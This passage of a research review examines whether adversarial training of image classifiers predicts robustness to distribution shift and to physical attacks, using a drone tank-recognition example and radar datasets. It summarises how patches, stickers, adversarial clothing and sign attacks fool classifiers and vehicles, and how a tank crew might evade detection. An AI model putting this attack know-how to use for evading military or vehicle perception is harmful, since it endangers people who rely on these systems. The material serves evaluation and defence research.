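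The result was similar with natural backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues retrained networks on each version of ImageNet-9 and attacked them on pictures from the same version. Matching backgrounds raised both ordinary and robust accuracy, and nearly always raised robust accuracy more.

If every tank in the drone's training and test pictures stands on sand, a classifier that relies on the sand could score better in a perturbation test. A buyer who saw only that score might prefer the classifier that depends most on the sand. The score would correctly measure resistance to small changes in desert pictures, but it would be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

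### When training against L-infinity attacks helps

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified conditions in which L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Their model has two classes, a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. The values of each feature form two normally distributed clouds. How easily a classifier can separate these clouds depends on

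m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

where ±μ are the clouds' centres and Σ describes their spread.

Adversarial training is difficult to analyze directly because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues simplified it to two stages. They trained a linear classifier on ordinary data, perturbed the training data once to mislead that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the result. They compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

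An example with invented numbers shows why the outcome varies. Suppose the shape and sand features both have centres at ±1, shape always matches the label, and sand matches it 60% of the time. If a feature's value counts as positive when it points to the correct label, shape averages 1 and sand averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, which removes a tenth of shape's signal and half of sand's. The second classifier should therefore rely less on sand.

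If sand matches the label 95% of the time, its average is 0.9, and the attack removes about a ninth of it. The features then hardly differ, and the result depends on which is easier to separate. If shape is centred at ±2, the attack removes 5% of shape's signal and 11% of sand's, which favours shape. If sand is centred at ±2 and shape at ±1, the attack removes 10% of shape's signal and 6% of sand's, which favours sand.

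Wang and colleagues' full calculations gave the same pattern. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the bias was moderate, and also when it was strong if the core feature was easier to separate. They reduced accuracy when the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate. L2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. An L2 attacker puts more of its budget into the features with larger weights, so it doesn't weaken a minor spurious feature the way an L-infinity attacker does.

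These conditions might explain why the L-infinity networks in the background tests divided almost evenly, but the theory alone isn't enough to tell. Wang and colleagues confirmed their results, including those for ordinary adversarial training, only on synthetic data with two features. They left real images to later work because it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in a photograph. To apply the theory, a contractor would need to know whether sand or tanks are easier for the drone's network to recognize. A background test would answer the practical question more directly.

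### Why noise and fog give opposite results

Ford and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training makes classifiers better at handling some common corruptions, such as noise and blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as the difference between sky and ground, while high frequencies are fine detail. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies, so noise adds a lot of fine detail by comparison. Many kinds of blur remove fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

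A network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with only their highest frequencies, which carry fine detail, was more than 50% accurate, although the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. Yin and colleagues thought these patterns were probably related to the non-robust features in the mislabelled-image experiments. They hypothesized that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on low frequencies.

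Researchers tested a standard network and an adversarially trained one by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did much better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. When the researchers added only very low-frequency noise, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

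They also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network, without adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under glass blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to produce the same kinds of gains and losses as adversarial training, which is good evidence for the hypothesis.

But frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency perturbations but less accurate in fog, falling from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest fog. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, which contain most of the picture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) later found that the frequencies a network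 is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued more broadly, in a 2019 comment in *Distill*, that adversarially trained networks are not robust in general. They thought these networks had come to rely on a different set of superficial patterns, and so might do worse in the real world. Their main example was Ford and colleagues' result for the most severe contrast change, which they mistakenly attributed to fog. They wanted researchers to test many kinds of shift instead of concentrating on small perturbations.

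The original team agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They replied that they had aimed to show that networks use patterns people cannot perceive, and that finding more such patterns in the fine detail of images supported their case. The two positions are compatible, because the reply defends claim 1, that brittle but predictive patterns cause the fragility, while the criticism is about whether removing those patterns makes a network reliable. The background tests published three years later support Hendrycks and Gilmer on reliability, at least for L2 training.

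### The budget matters

The size of the perturbations used in training can also reverse the result. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that training against L-infinity attacks can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on images with fog or low contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that such studies had used published robust models without adjusting the size of the perturbations used to train them.

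They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. Average accuracy on common corruptions was 74.6% for the standard network, 82.7% with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. The results for L2 budgets, in percent, show how much the best choice depends on the corruption:

| Corruption | Standard | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
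| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions falls even at the smallest budget, so choosing the budget carefully doesn't remove the conflict. On noise, blur and compression, accuracy rises and then falls as the budget grows. Kireev and colleagues attribute the later fall to the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with larger budgets. Average accuracy across corruptions is highest at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10. The network with the highest robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore probably not the one that handles corruptions best.

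Training on such tiny changes can help with much larger ones. Most of the corruptions have an average L2 length of more than 2, over twenty times the perturbation budget that worked best in training. A network trained only on pictures with random noise, however, did best near the noise level it was trained on and worse when there was less noise. Mixing in clean pictures reduced this problem and raised the network's average accuracy on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%.

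Adversarial training with the 1/255 budget also reduced the average gap between the CIFAR-10 network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted pictures, from 16.6 to 10.8 points. A smaller gap could be useful if a drone passes uncertain cases to an analyst. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, however, the gap grew from 10.0 to 12.4 points with the best L-infinity budget, while L2 training reduced it slightly to 9.4.

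The gains in accuracy were also much smaller on those 100 classes. Accuracy on corruptions rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity training and to 48.4% with L2 training. Neither method improved accuracy on natural shifts. It stayed at 33.2% on ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions, and it fell on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs from 5.9% to 5.0% with L-infinity training and to 5.5% with L2 training. Kireev and colleagues chose these budgets to suit corruptions, so another budget might have done better on natural shifts.

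Yin and colleagues compared adversarial training with AutoAugment, which trains a network on images with varied changes to colour and geometry. AutoAugment averaged 86.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, against 81.0% for adversarial training. It reached 94.6% on fog, but did worse than adversarial training on several corruptions, including glass blur and JPEG compression. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on uncorrupted images, and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the network would not train on corruptions used in the test.

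### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, got better results under shift by training on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Their method, AdvProp, minimizes the sum of the two losses:

L(θ, x, y) + max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Training on a mix of ordinary and attacked pictures usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues attributed this to batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. These averages and spreads differ between ordinary and attacked pictures, so a shared estimate fits neither. AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for attacked pictures and drops them after training. Both kinds of picture share all the network's other weights.

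AdvProp raised the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points to 85.2%. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 7.0 points to 44.7% and reduced errors on common corruptions. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs, so training on adversarial examples can evidently help a network handle a natural shift. The benefit depended on the network's size, and the smaller EfficientNet-B3 gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A.

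This result favours training with small perturbations, but it doesn't show that networks with high robust accuracy do better under shift. AdvProp is designed to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the finished network uses only the normalization learned from them. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 on attacked pictures alone, its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for the standard version.

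Kireev and colleagues' figures suggest that AdvProp preserves more of what a standard network learns than L2 adversarial training does, but protects less against noise. On CIFAR-10 images with fog, AdvProp had 88.2% accuracy, almost the same as the standard network's 88.5%, while L2 training had 77.5%. With Gaussian noise, AdvProp had 77.0% accuracy and L2 training had 83.4%.

### Reusing a robust network for a new task

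Robust networks also do well at transfer learning, which means adapting a network trained on one task to another. (This is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples between models.) Salman and colleagues took ImageNet networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a new linear classifier on their outputs for each of twelve image datasets. The best adversarially trained network matched or beat the standard one on all twelve. The largest differences in accuracy were on CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 81.3%) and the similar CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%).

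Retraining all the weights made the differences much smaller. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks reached 98.7%, against 97.7% for standard ones. They were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture. They had these advantages despite lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, which usually predicts how well a network adapts.

The best training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that resolution was the reason, since CIFAR's small images still lack fine detail after being enlarged to ImageNet size. When they shrank the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of the budget became almost identical to that on CIFAR. This fits the frequency explanation, because ignoring fine detail does not hurt a network's performance on images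 that have none.

Each robust network received labelled examples of the new task, so these results don't show that it can handle a shift without them. A contractor with a few hundred labelled pictures of tanks in snow might do well to start from an adversarially trained network. If the drone has to fly over snow without retraining, the results give little evidence about which network is better.

Retraining can also bring out a weakness, because good general features don't stop a network from relying on a spurious one that helps classify the new training pictures. The Waterbirds test used networks from the same collection and likewise trained only a new final layer, but its training pictures linked birds to backgrounds. The networks that had learned well from Salman and colleagues' data now depended more on whether the background was land or water.

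### Why the effect depends on the shift

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse and more on patterns that take a large change to reverse. This helps under a shift that destroys the fragile patterns and leaves the sturdier ones alone, as noise and JPEG compression mostly do. It hurts when the shift affects the sturdier patterns, as fog and new backgrounds can. It also hurts when the fragile patterns would have remained useful, because the network loses that information without any benefit.

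Claim 3 is therefore partly right about shifts that damage fine detail, but wrong as a general statement about natural shifts. A new camera and a new landscape are both natural shifts, yet they could have opposite effects on the same pair of networks.

Suppose the drone's standard classifier relies partly on traces of the camera's compression, and the adversarially trained version relies more on sand instead. The adversarially trained version should then do better with a new camera over the same desert, but worse with the old camera over snow. A trial that changed both the camera and the ground might find no difference, and the tester could wrongly conclude that adversarial training had no effect. Photographing the same vehicles with both cameras on both kinds of ground would separate the two effects.

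## Physical attacks and whether they use the same weakness

According to claim 4, physical attacks exploit the same brittle patterns as small perturbations. If so, training a classifier to resist small perturbations should also protect it from stickers, patches and printed panels. In tests on faces, road signs, videos and people in patterned clothing, this training usually gives much less protection against physical attacks than against small perturbations, and in some cases it makes the classifier easier to fool.

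### What a camera does to a faint pattern

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to attacking a classifier by altering a real object. The attacker can change only the object's surface, not the background. As a car approaches a road sign, the distance and angle change continuously, and light and weather alter the sign's appearance. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a camera may not register a very faint change.

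Fine patterns are especially hard for a camera to capture from a distance. Suppose a pattern is made of slightly lighter and slightly darker dots, each filling one pixel in a close-up. From twice as far away, each pixel covers four dots, so their differences mostly cancel out. Coarse patterns with strong contrast are more likely to survive.

Working attacks therefore tend to make large, visible changes to a small area. For example, adversarial eyeglass frames can cover 6.5% of a face picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 9,800 colour values. Changing each of those values by half its range gives an L2 length of about 49, while changing every value in the picture by 8/255 gives only about 12. Changes of that size are also about sixteen times the L-infinity budget of 8/255, so robust accuracy measured within that budget does not apply to the frames.

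### The dispute over viewpoints

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) traces the first physical demonstration to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, who in 2016 printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Classifiers still mislabelled the photographs. That same year, other researchers fooled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. Both groups worked at short range and in fairly steady conditions.

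In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that such attacks would fail on the road. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from two distances, and ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector that finds objects in a wide scene as well as labelling them. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

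The evidence did not fully support that conclusion. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One set of perturbations, made to fool a separate sign classifier, was more effective from further away. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of the signs altered in this way and 67% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 7% and 30%. Lu and colleagues thought this was because these perturbations were coarser and so easier to make out from a distance.

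Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) replied in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle 82% of the time and a turtle 2% of the time. They found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work over a wider range of views. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

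In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) responded by running YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the stickered signs. Both detected these signs about as well as ordinary ones. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself and rarely frames it exactly. By December, three members of the group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, but they reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that this took large perturbations.

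The dispute showed that a physical attack can survive changes of viewpoint, and that the faint changes used in digital tests are a poor model of what such an attack looks like. It did not settle whether the larger changes in physical attacks exploit the same patterns as the faint ones. Testing that requires comparing differently trained models.

### Testing perturbation-trained models with glasses and stickers

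Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) made that comparison in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They added the glasses and stickers to digital images instead of printing them, which makes the attacker's task easier because the attack doesn't have to work despite printing or changes of viewpoint.

They tested two defences: adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with different random noise and takes the most common answer. Randomized smoothing works best against L2 perturbations.

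The first task was to recognize ten people, which the standard network did with 98.9% accuracy. Under the eyeglass attack, the best adversarially trained network's accuracy fell below 40%. Its training had already lowered its accuracy on unaltered faces to below 70%. With randomized smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often almost zero.

The second task used 40 stop signs. The strongest sticker attack cut the standard network's accuracy from 100% to 25%. The best adversarially trained network kept 42.5% accuracy, and randomized smoothing kept 62.5%. Because the sample is so small, the gap between the standard and adversarially trained networks is only seven signs.

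These failures would mean little if the defences did not work against the perturbations they were trained to resist, so Wu and colleagues tested the networks on those too. One adversarially trained face network kept 73.6% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with zero for the standard network. A smoothed face network kept 83.0% against changes of L2 length 3, compared with 3.2% for the standard one. Since the defences worked here, Wu and colleagues concluded that small perturbations are the wrong model of a physical attack. The check is incomplete for faces, because the adversarially trained networks it covered had learned from gradually increasing perturbation budgets, and the network that did best against the glasses had not.

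Wu and colleagues then trained networks on pictures with occlusions, which are rectangles of adversarial content placed where they do the most harm. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign picture. The best of these networks kept 90.5% accuracy under the sticker attack, although no training picture contained those stickers. Training on occlusions also made networks much better at resisting the glasses attack. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three sign networks under both kinds of attack. The last column covers all types of sign, not just stop signs.

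| Training | Unaltered stop signs | Stop signs with stickers | All signs, perturbed by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Small perturbations | 97.5 | 42.5 | 86.8 |
| Occlusions | 100 | 88.5 | 42.8 |

On signs, each kind of training added more than 60 points against its own attack and about 18 points against the other, so the two weaknesses seem to overlap somewhat. On faces, training against occlusion hardly helped against small perturbations. Four occlusion-trained networks scored between 0.4% and 3.4% at 4/255, compared with 1.7% for the standard network and 83.8% for one trained on small perturbations.

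### When the training backfires

A third attack in the same study used adversarial patches, which are squares placed at random positions in the picture. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Pictures and share covered | Standard | Trained on small perturbations | Trained on occlusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 |
| Faces, 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 |
| Faces, 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 |
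| Signs, 5% | 75.9 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| Signs, 10% | 58.6 | 70.2 | 88.4 |
| Signs, 20% | 33.1 | 51.1 | 72.3 |

Training on small perturbations helped against patches of every size on signs. On faces, it made the network far more vulnerable to the smallest patch, lowering accuracy by 32 points, compared with 5 points on unaltered faces.

Tsipras and colleagues' model suggests how this could happen. Its standard classifier averages 10,000 weak features, while its adversarially trained classifier relies on one strong feature. If an attacker can change only one feature, but by as much as 2, changing a weak feature moves the average by 0.0002, which almost never changes the standard classifier's answer. Changing the strong feature reverses the adversarially trained classifier's answer. Real networks are less extreme, but a network that has learned to rely on a few robust features of a face could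 similarly be easier to fool when one of them is covered.

A classifier that scores higher on a perturbation test could therefore be either harder or easier to fool with the tank crew's panel. This depends partly on whether the classifier has come to rely on a few large cues that a panel can cover, such as the gun barrel, instead of many faint ones.

### The same split in video

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, ran a similar comparison on networks that recognize human actions in video. Besides small perturbations of up to 4/255, they used three attacks that can change a pixel by any amount. One fills a rectangle in each frame, one fills a border around it, and one changes 100 scattered pixels. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

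| Trained on | Unaltered | Small perturbations | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Small perturbations | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
| Rectangles | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| Borders | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

The second and third rows show that each kind of training protects well against its own attack and poorly against the other. The attacks ran for only five steps, so stronger ones would probably lower all these figures, but the contrast is large.

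Small perturbations and physical attacks may exploit the same weakness, even if training on one does not protect against the other. In the last row, training on borders gave almost no protection against rectangles, although both attacks fill a connected region with arbitrary colours. If every such failure revealed a separate weakness, even these two similar attacks would have to exploit different ones. Adversarial training may only teach a network to cope with the changes it has seen, without removing the underlying weakness that other changes exploit.

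A network trained on changes of at most 4/255 kept 67.1% accuracy when 100 scattered pixels in each frame could take any value. Large changes to individual pixels are therefore not enough to defeat it. The rectangle covered 900 pixels, so its larger area, its connected shape or both must explain its greater effect.

One network can be trained to resist both kinds of attack. Lo and Patel gave a network separate normalization layers for ordinary, slightly perturbed and physically altered videos, much as AdvProp does for ordinary and attacked pictures. The network was 74.2% accurate on unaltered videos, 44.6% against small perturbations and 58.6% against rectangles. A buyer can therefore ask for both kinds of resistance, but would have to test each one separately.

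### The case for a shared cause

Digital and physical attacks usually both follow the gradient of the model's loss, although a physical attack confines the changes to part of an object. This similarity is weak evidence for claim 4, because following the gradient leads to whatever changes the model's answer most, whether that is a brittle pattern or a large visible one.

The linear model from 2014 is a better argument for a shared weakness. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 150,528 values in a face picture a weight of size m. Moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the score by about 4,720m. Eyeglass frames that change 6.5% of the values by half their range can change it by about 4,890m. Both attacks add up the effects of many small weights, so shrinking the weights would help against both. If standard networks are roughly linear in this sense, their weaknesses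 to the two attacks have a common origin, even though the perturbations look nothing alike.

Recent tests on detectors give this argument some support. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared standard detectors, detectors trained on small perturbations, and detectors trained with the paper's own method, which combines patches with small perturbations over the whole picture. The attacks tried to hide people from the detectors with a patch or clothing with a printed pattern. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

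| Detector and attack | Standard | Small perturbations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, repeating pattern | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, camouflage pattern | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, repeating pattern | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| FCOS, camouflage pattern | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, patch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
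| DN-DETR, repeating pattern | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| DN-DETR, camouflage pattern | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

Training on small perturbations alone raised six of the nine scores, some of them by 30 points or more. For Faster R-CNN, this training protected better against the patterned clothing than any of ten defences that did not use adversarial training, many of which were designed to stop patches. The standard Faster R-CNN scored 86.4 on people in ordinary clothing and the perturbation-trained one scored 92.5, a difference too small to explain gains of 30 points or more. But the same training lowered FCOS's score under the patch attack by 24 points, and DN-DETR trained this way failed against both kinds of clothing.

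Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on patches alone. It scored 35.4 against patches and 1.6 against the repeating pattern, at most slightly better than the standard detector. Adding perturbations of at most 4/255 to the training pictures raised these scores to 72.8 and 24.9. This is the best evidence here that the weaknesses are connected, because training on changes too faint to print helped against changes that people could wear. Another possible explanation is that the faint perturbations forced the detector to cope with disturbance across the whole picture. Small patches leave most of the picture unchanged, so a detector trained on them alone may learn to handle only small squares.

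Nearly all these scores come from simulated clothing. Li and colleagues also ran detectors on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes. The standard Faster R-CNN often missed the people, while the version with combined training detected them in most frames.

Results are more mixed when patches made for one network are tried on others. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) tests ten patches, each covering 5% of the image and aimed at a label such as "banana". They were made for three standard networks and tested on 127. Among the networks examined in detail, three standard ones that played no part in making the patches lost 20 to 28 points of accuracy, and three adversarially trained ones lost 13 to 16. The adversarially trained networks gave the attacker's label at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the standard ones.

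This fits claim 4 in one respect, since whatever makes a standard network predict "banana" seems to have little effect on a network trained to resist small perturbations. But patches made for standard networks are an easy test for any network that uses different features. When Wu and colleagues targeted each network directly, the adversarially trained ones did badly.

Together, the results support a weak version of claim 4, in which the two kinds of attack share some causes in some networks. They don't support using one test in place of the other. The effect of training on small perturbations ranged from a gain of 39 points to a loss of 32, depending on the network, the task and the attack, and nobody can yet predict whether a new classifier will gain or lose.

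### Attacks on whole driving systems

Fooling a classifier in a vehicle may not fool the larger system it is part of. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they made the attacks for two public models and relied on them transferring to the cars.

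The researchers drove each car past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park, three times for each combination of car, sign and attack. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car, the attack hid a stop sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Testing only the vulnerable car's stop-sign function would have led to a very different conclusion from testing the other three cars.

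Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs explains part of the difference. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, until the car passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. For example, if an attack had an independent 90% chance of success at each of ten moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

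Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed stop signs had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software probably matters too. The test is therefore better evidence of how widely published attacks work than of which patterns they exploit. An attacker who obtained a car's software might do much better.

More recent tests also give very different results depending on what the attacker knows and what counts as success:

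- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed patches around the edges of traffic signs fooled classifiers close to 80% of the time when the attacker knew the model. The signs were prints on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones.
- In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle displaying adversarial patches drove ahead of a simulated self-driving car and led it to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.
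- *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on systems that plan a car's path from camera images. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two such systems rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but neither left the road or drove the wrong way. The rates are a sixth and a third, so they could reflect very few scenes.

By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a component miss more than 70% of objects without affecting the driving system as a whole. Tracking and planning can make up for a component's errors. The systems in *Off the Rails* use a single model to go from images to a planned path, which may leave fewer chances to correct a mistake.

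Memory can also help an attacker. To make a car detect a sign that isn't there, an attack needs to succeed only once. If it has ten independent chances, each with a 10% probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the drone's software keeps a label once it has assigned one, the tank crew will struggle to hide for a whole flight, but a decoy may need to look like a tank in only a few frames. A test that scores single images would miss both effects, whether the images contain small perturbations or pictures of real panels.

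## Evidence from radar, overhead imagery and military testing

Nearly all the experiments described so far used ordinary photographs, most of them taken from close by. A military classifier may have to use radar images, or photographs taken from so high up that a vehicle is only a few dozen pixels across. There is much less public research on such images. In one case, adversarial training clearly helped on real test images, but the research also found large failures that are easier to find without a small-perturbation test.

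### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar makes a picture of the ground by combining the echoes of many pulses sent from a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for echoes from the surrounding ground.

MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main test for classifiers of such images for more than 25 years. Researchers usually train on images taken at a depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar looks) of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%.

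Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of that score depends on the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image, leaving only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames correctly identified 73.3% of the missing vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the central 64 by 64 pixels scored 98.5%, so the vehicle is sufficient but not necessary for a high score.

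*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) points out that the training and test images in MSTAR show exactly the same vehicles in the same positions on the ground. A network can therefore learn which piece of grassland goes with which vehicle. Researchers have warned about this since 2004.

Shaya's frames show how much information the clutter contains, not how much a network uses it when the vehicle is also visible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated the latter with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players are the clutter c, the target t and the shadow s. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the listed regions, with noise in place of the others. The clutter's credit is

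φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)],

which is the average change in score from adding the clutter, over every order in which the three regions could appear.

Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter. This reliance was partly due to brightness, because the contrast between vehicle and clutter differed by class in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this contrast, the clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

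Clutter is a spurious feature that anyone can see in the image. A tester can check whether a classifier relies on it by covering up the vehicles in existing images. This takes about as little work as a small-perturbation test, and the results are much easier to interpret.

A newer public set, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. On its standard split, Shaya's network scored 90.8% with the whole image and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. That split divides the images at random, so near-identical views of one vehicle in one place can end up in both training and test sets. A harder split trains on two simple scenes and tests on three cluttered ones. The accuracies, in percent, were:

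| What the network sees | New images of the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

In new scenes the background hurts the network's performance, which is 8 points better without it. But even the network given "vehicle only" images lost 64 points, so the background does not explain the whole loss. Some ground remained visible in those images, because the square around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45. The vehicle's own echoes may also change with its surroundings. Shaya did not test whether robustness to small perturbations would have predicted any of this loss.

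Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 99.1% on MSTAR, the same as the network pretrained on photographs. It scored 79.2% on the frames of clutter, 6 points higher than the photograph-pretrained network, and only 16.8% in the new scenes.

Viewing angle affects accuracy as much as scenery does. With the number of training images held fixed, average accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In another test, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle, but for a few the nearest were 45° away. Accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle, because the network mostly misclassified them as types that did. A drone's classifier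 could therefore have good average accuracy but fail on a new tank that lacks training images from the relevant angle.

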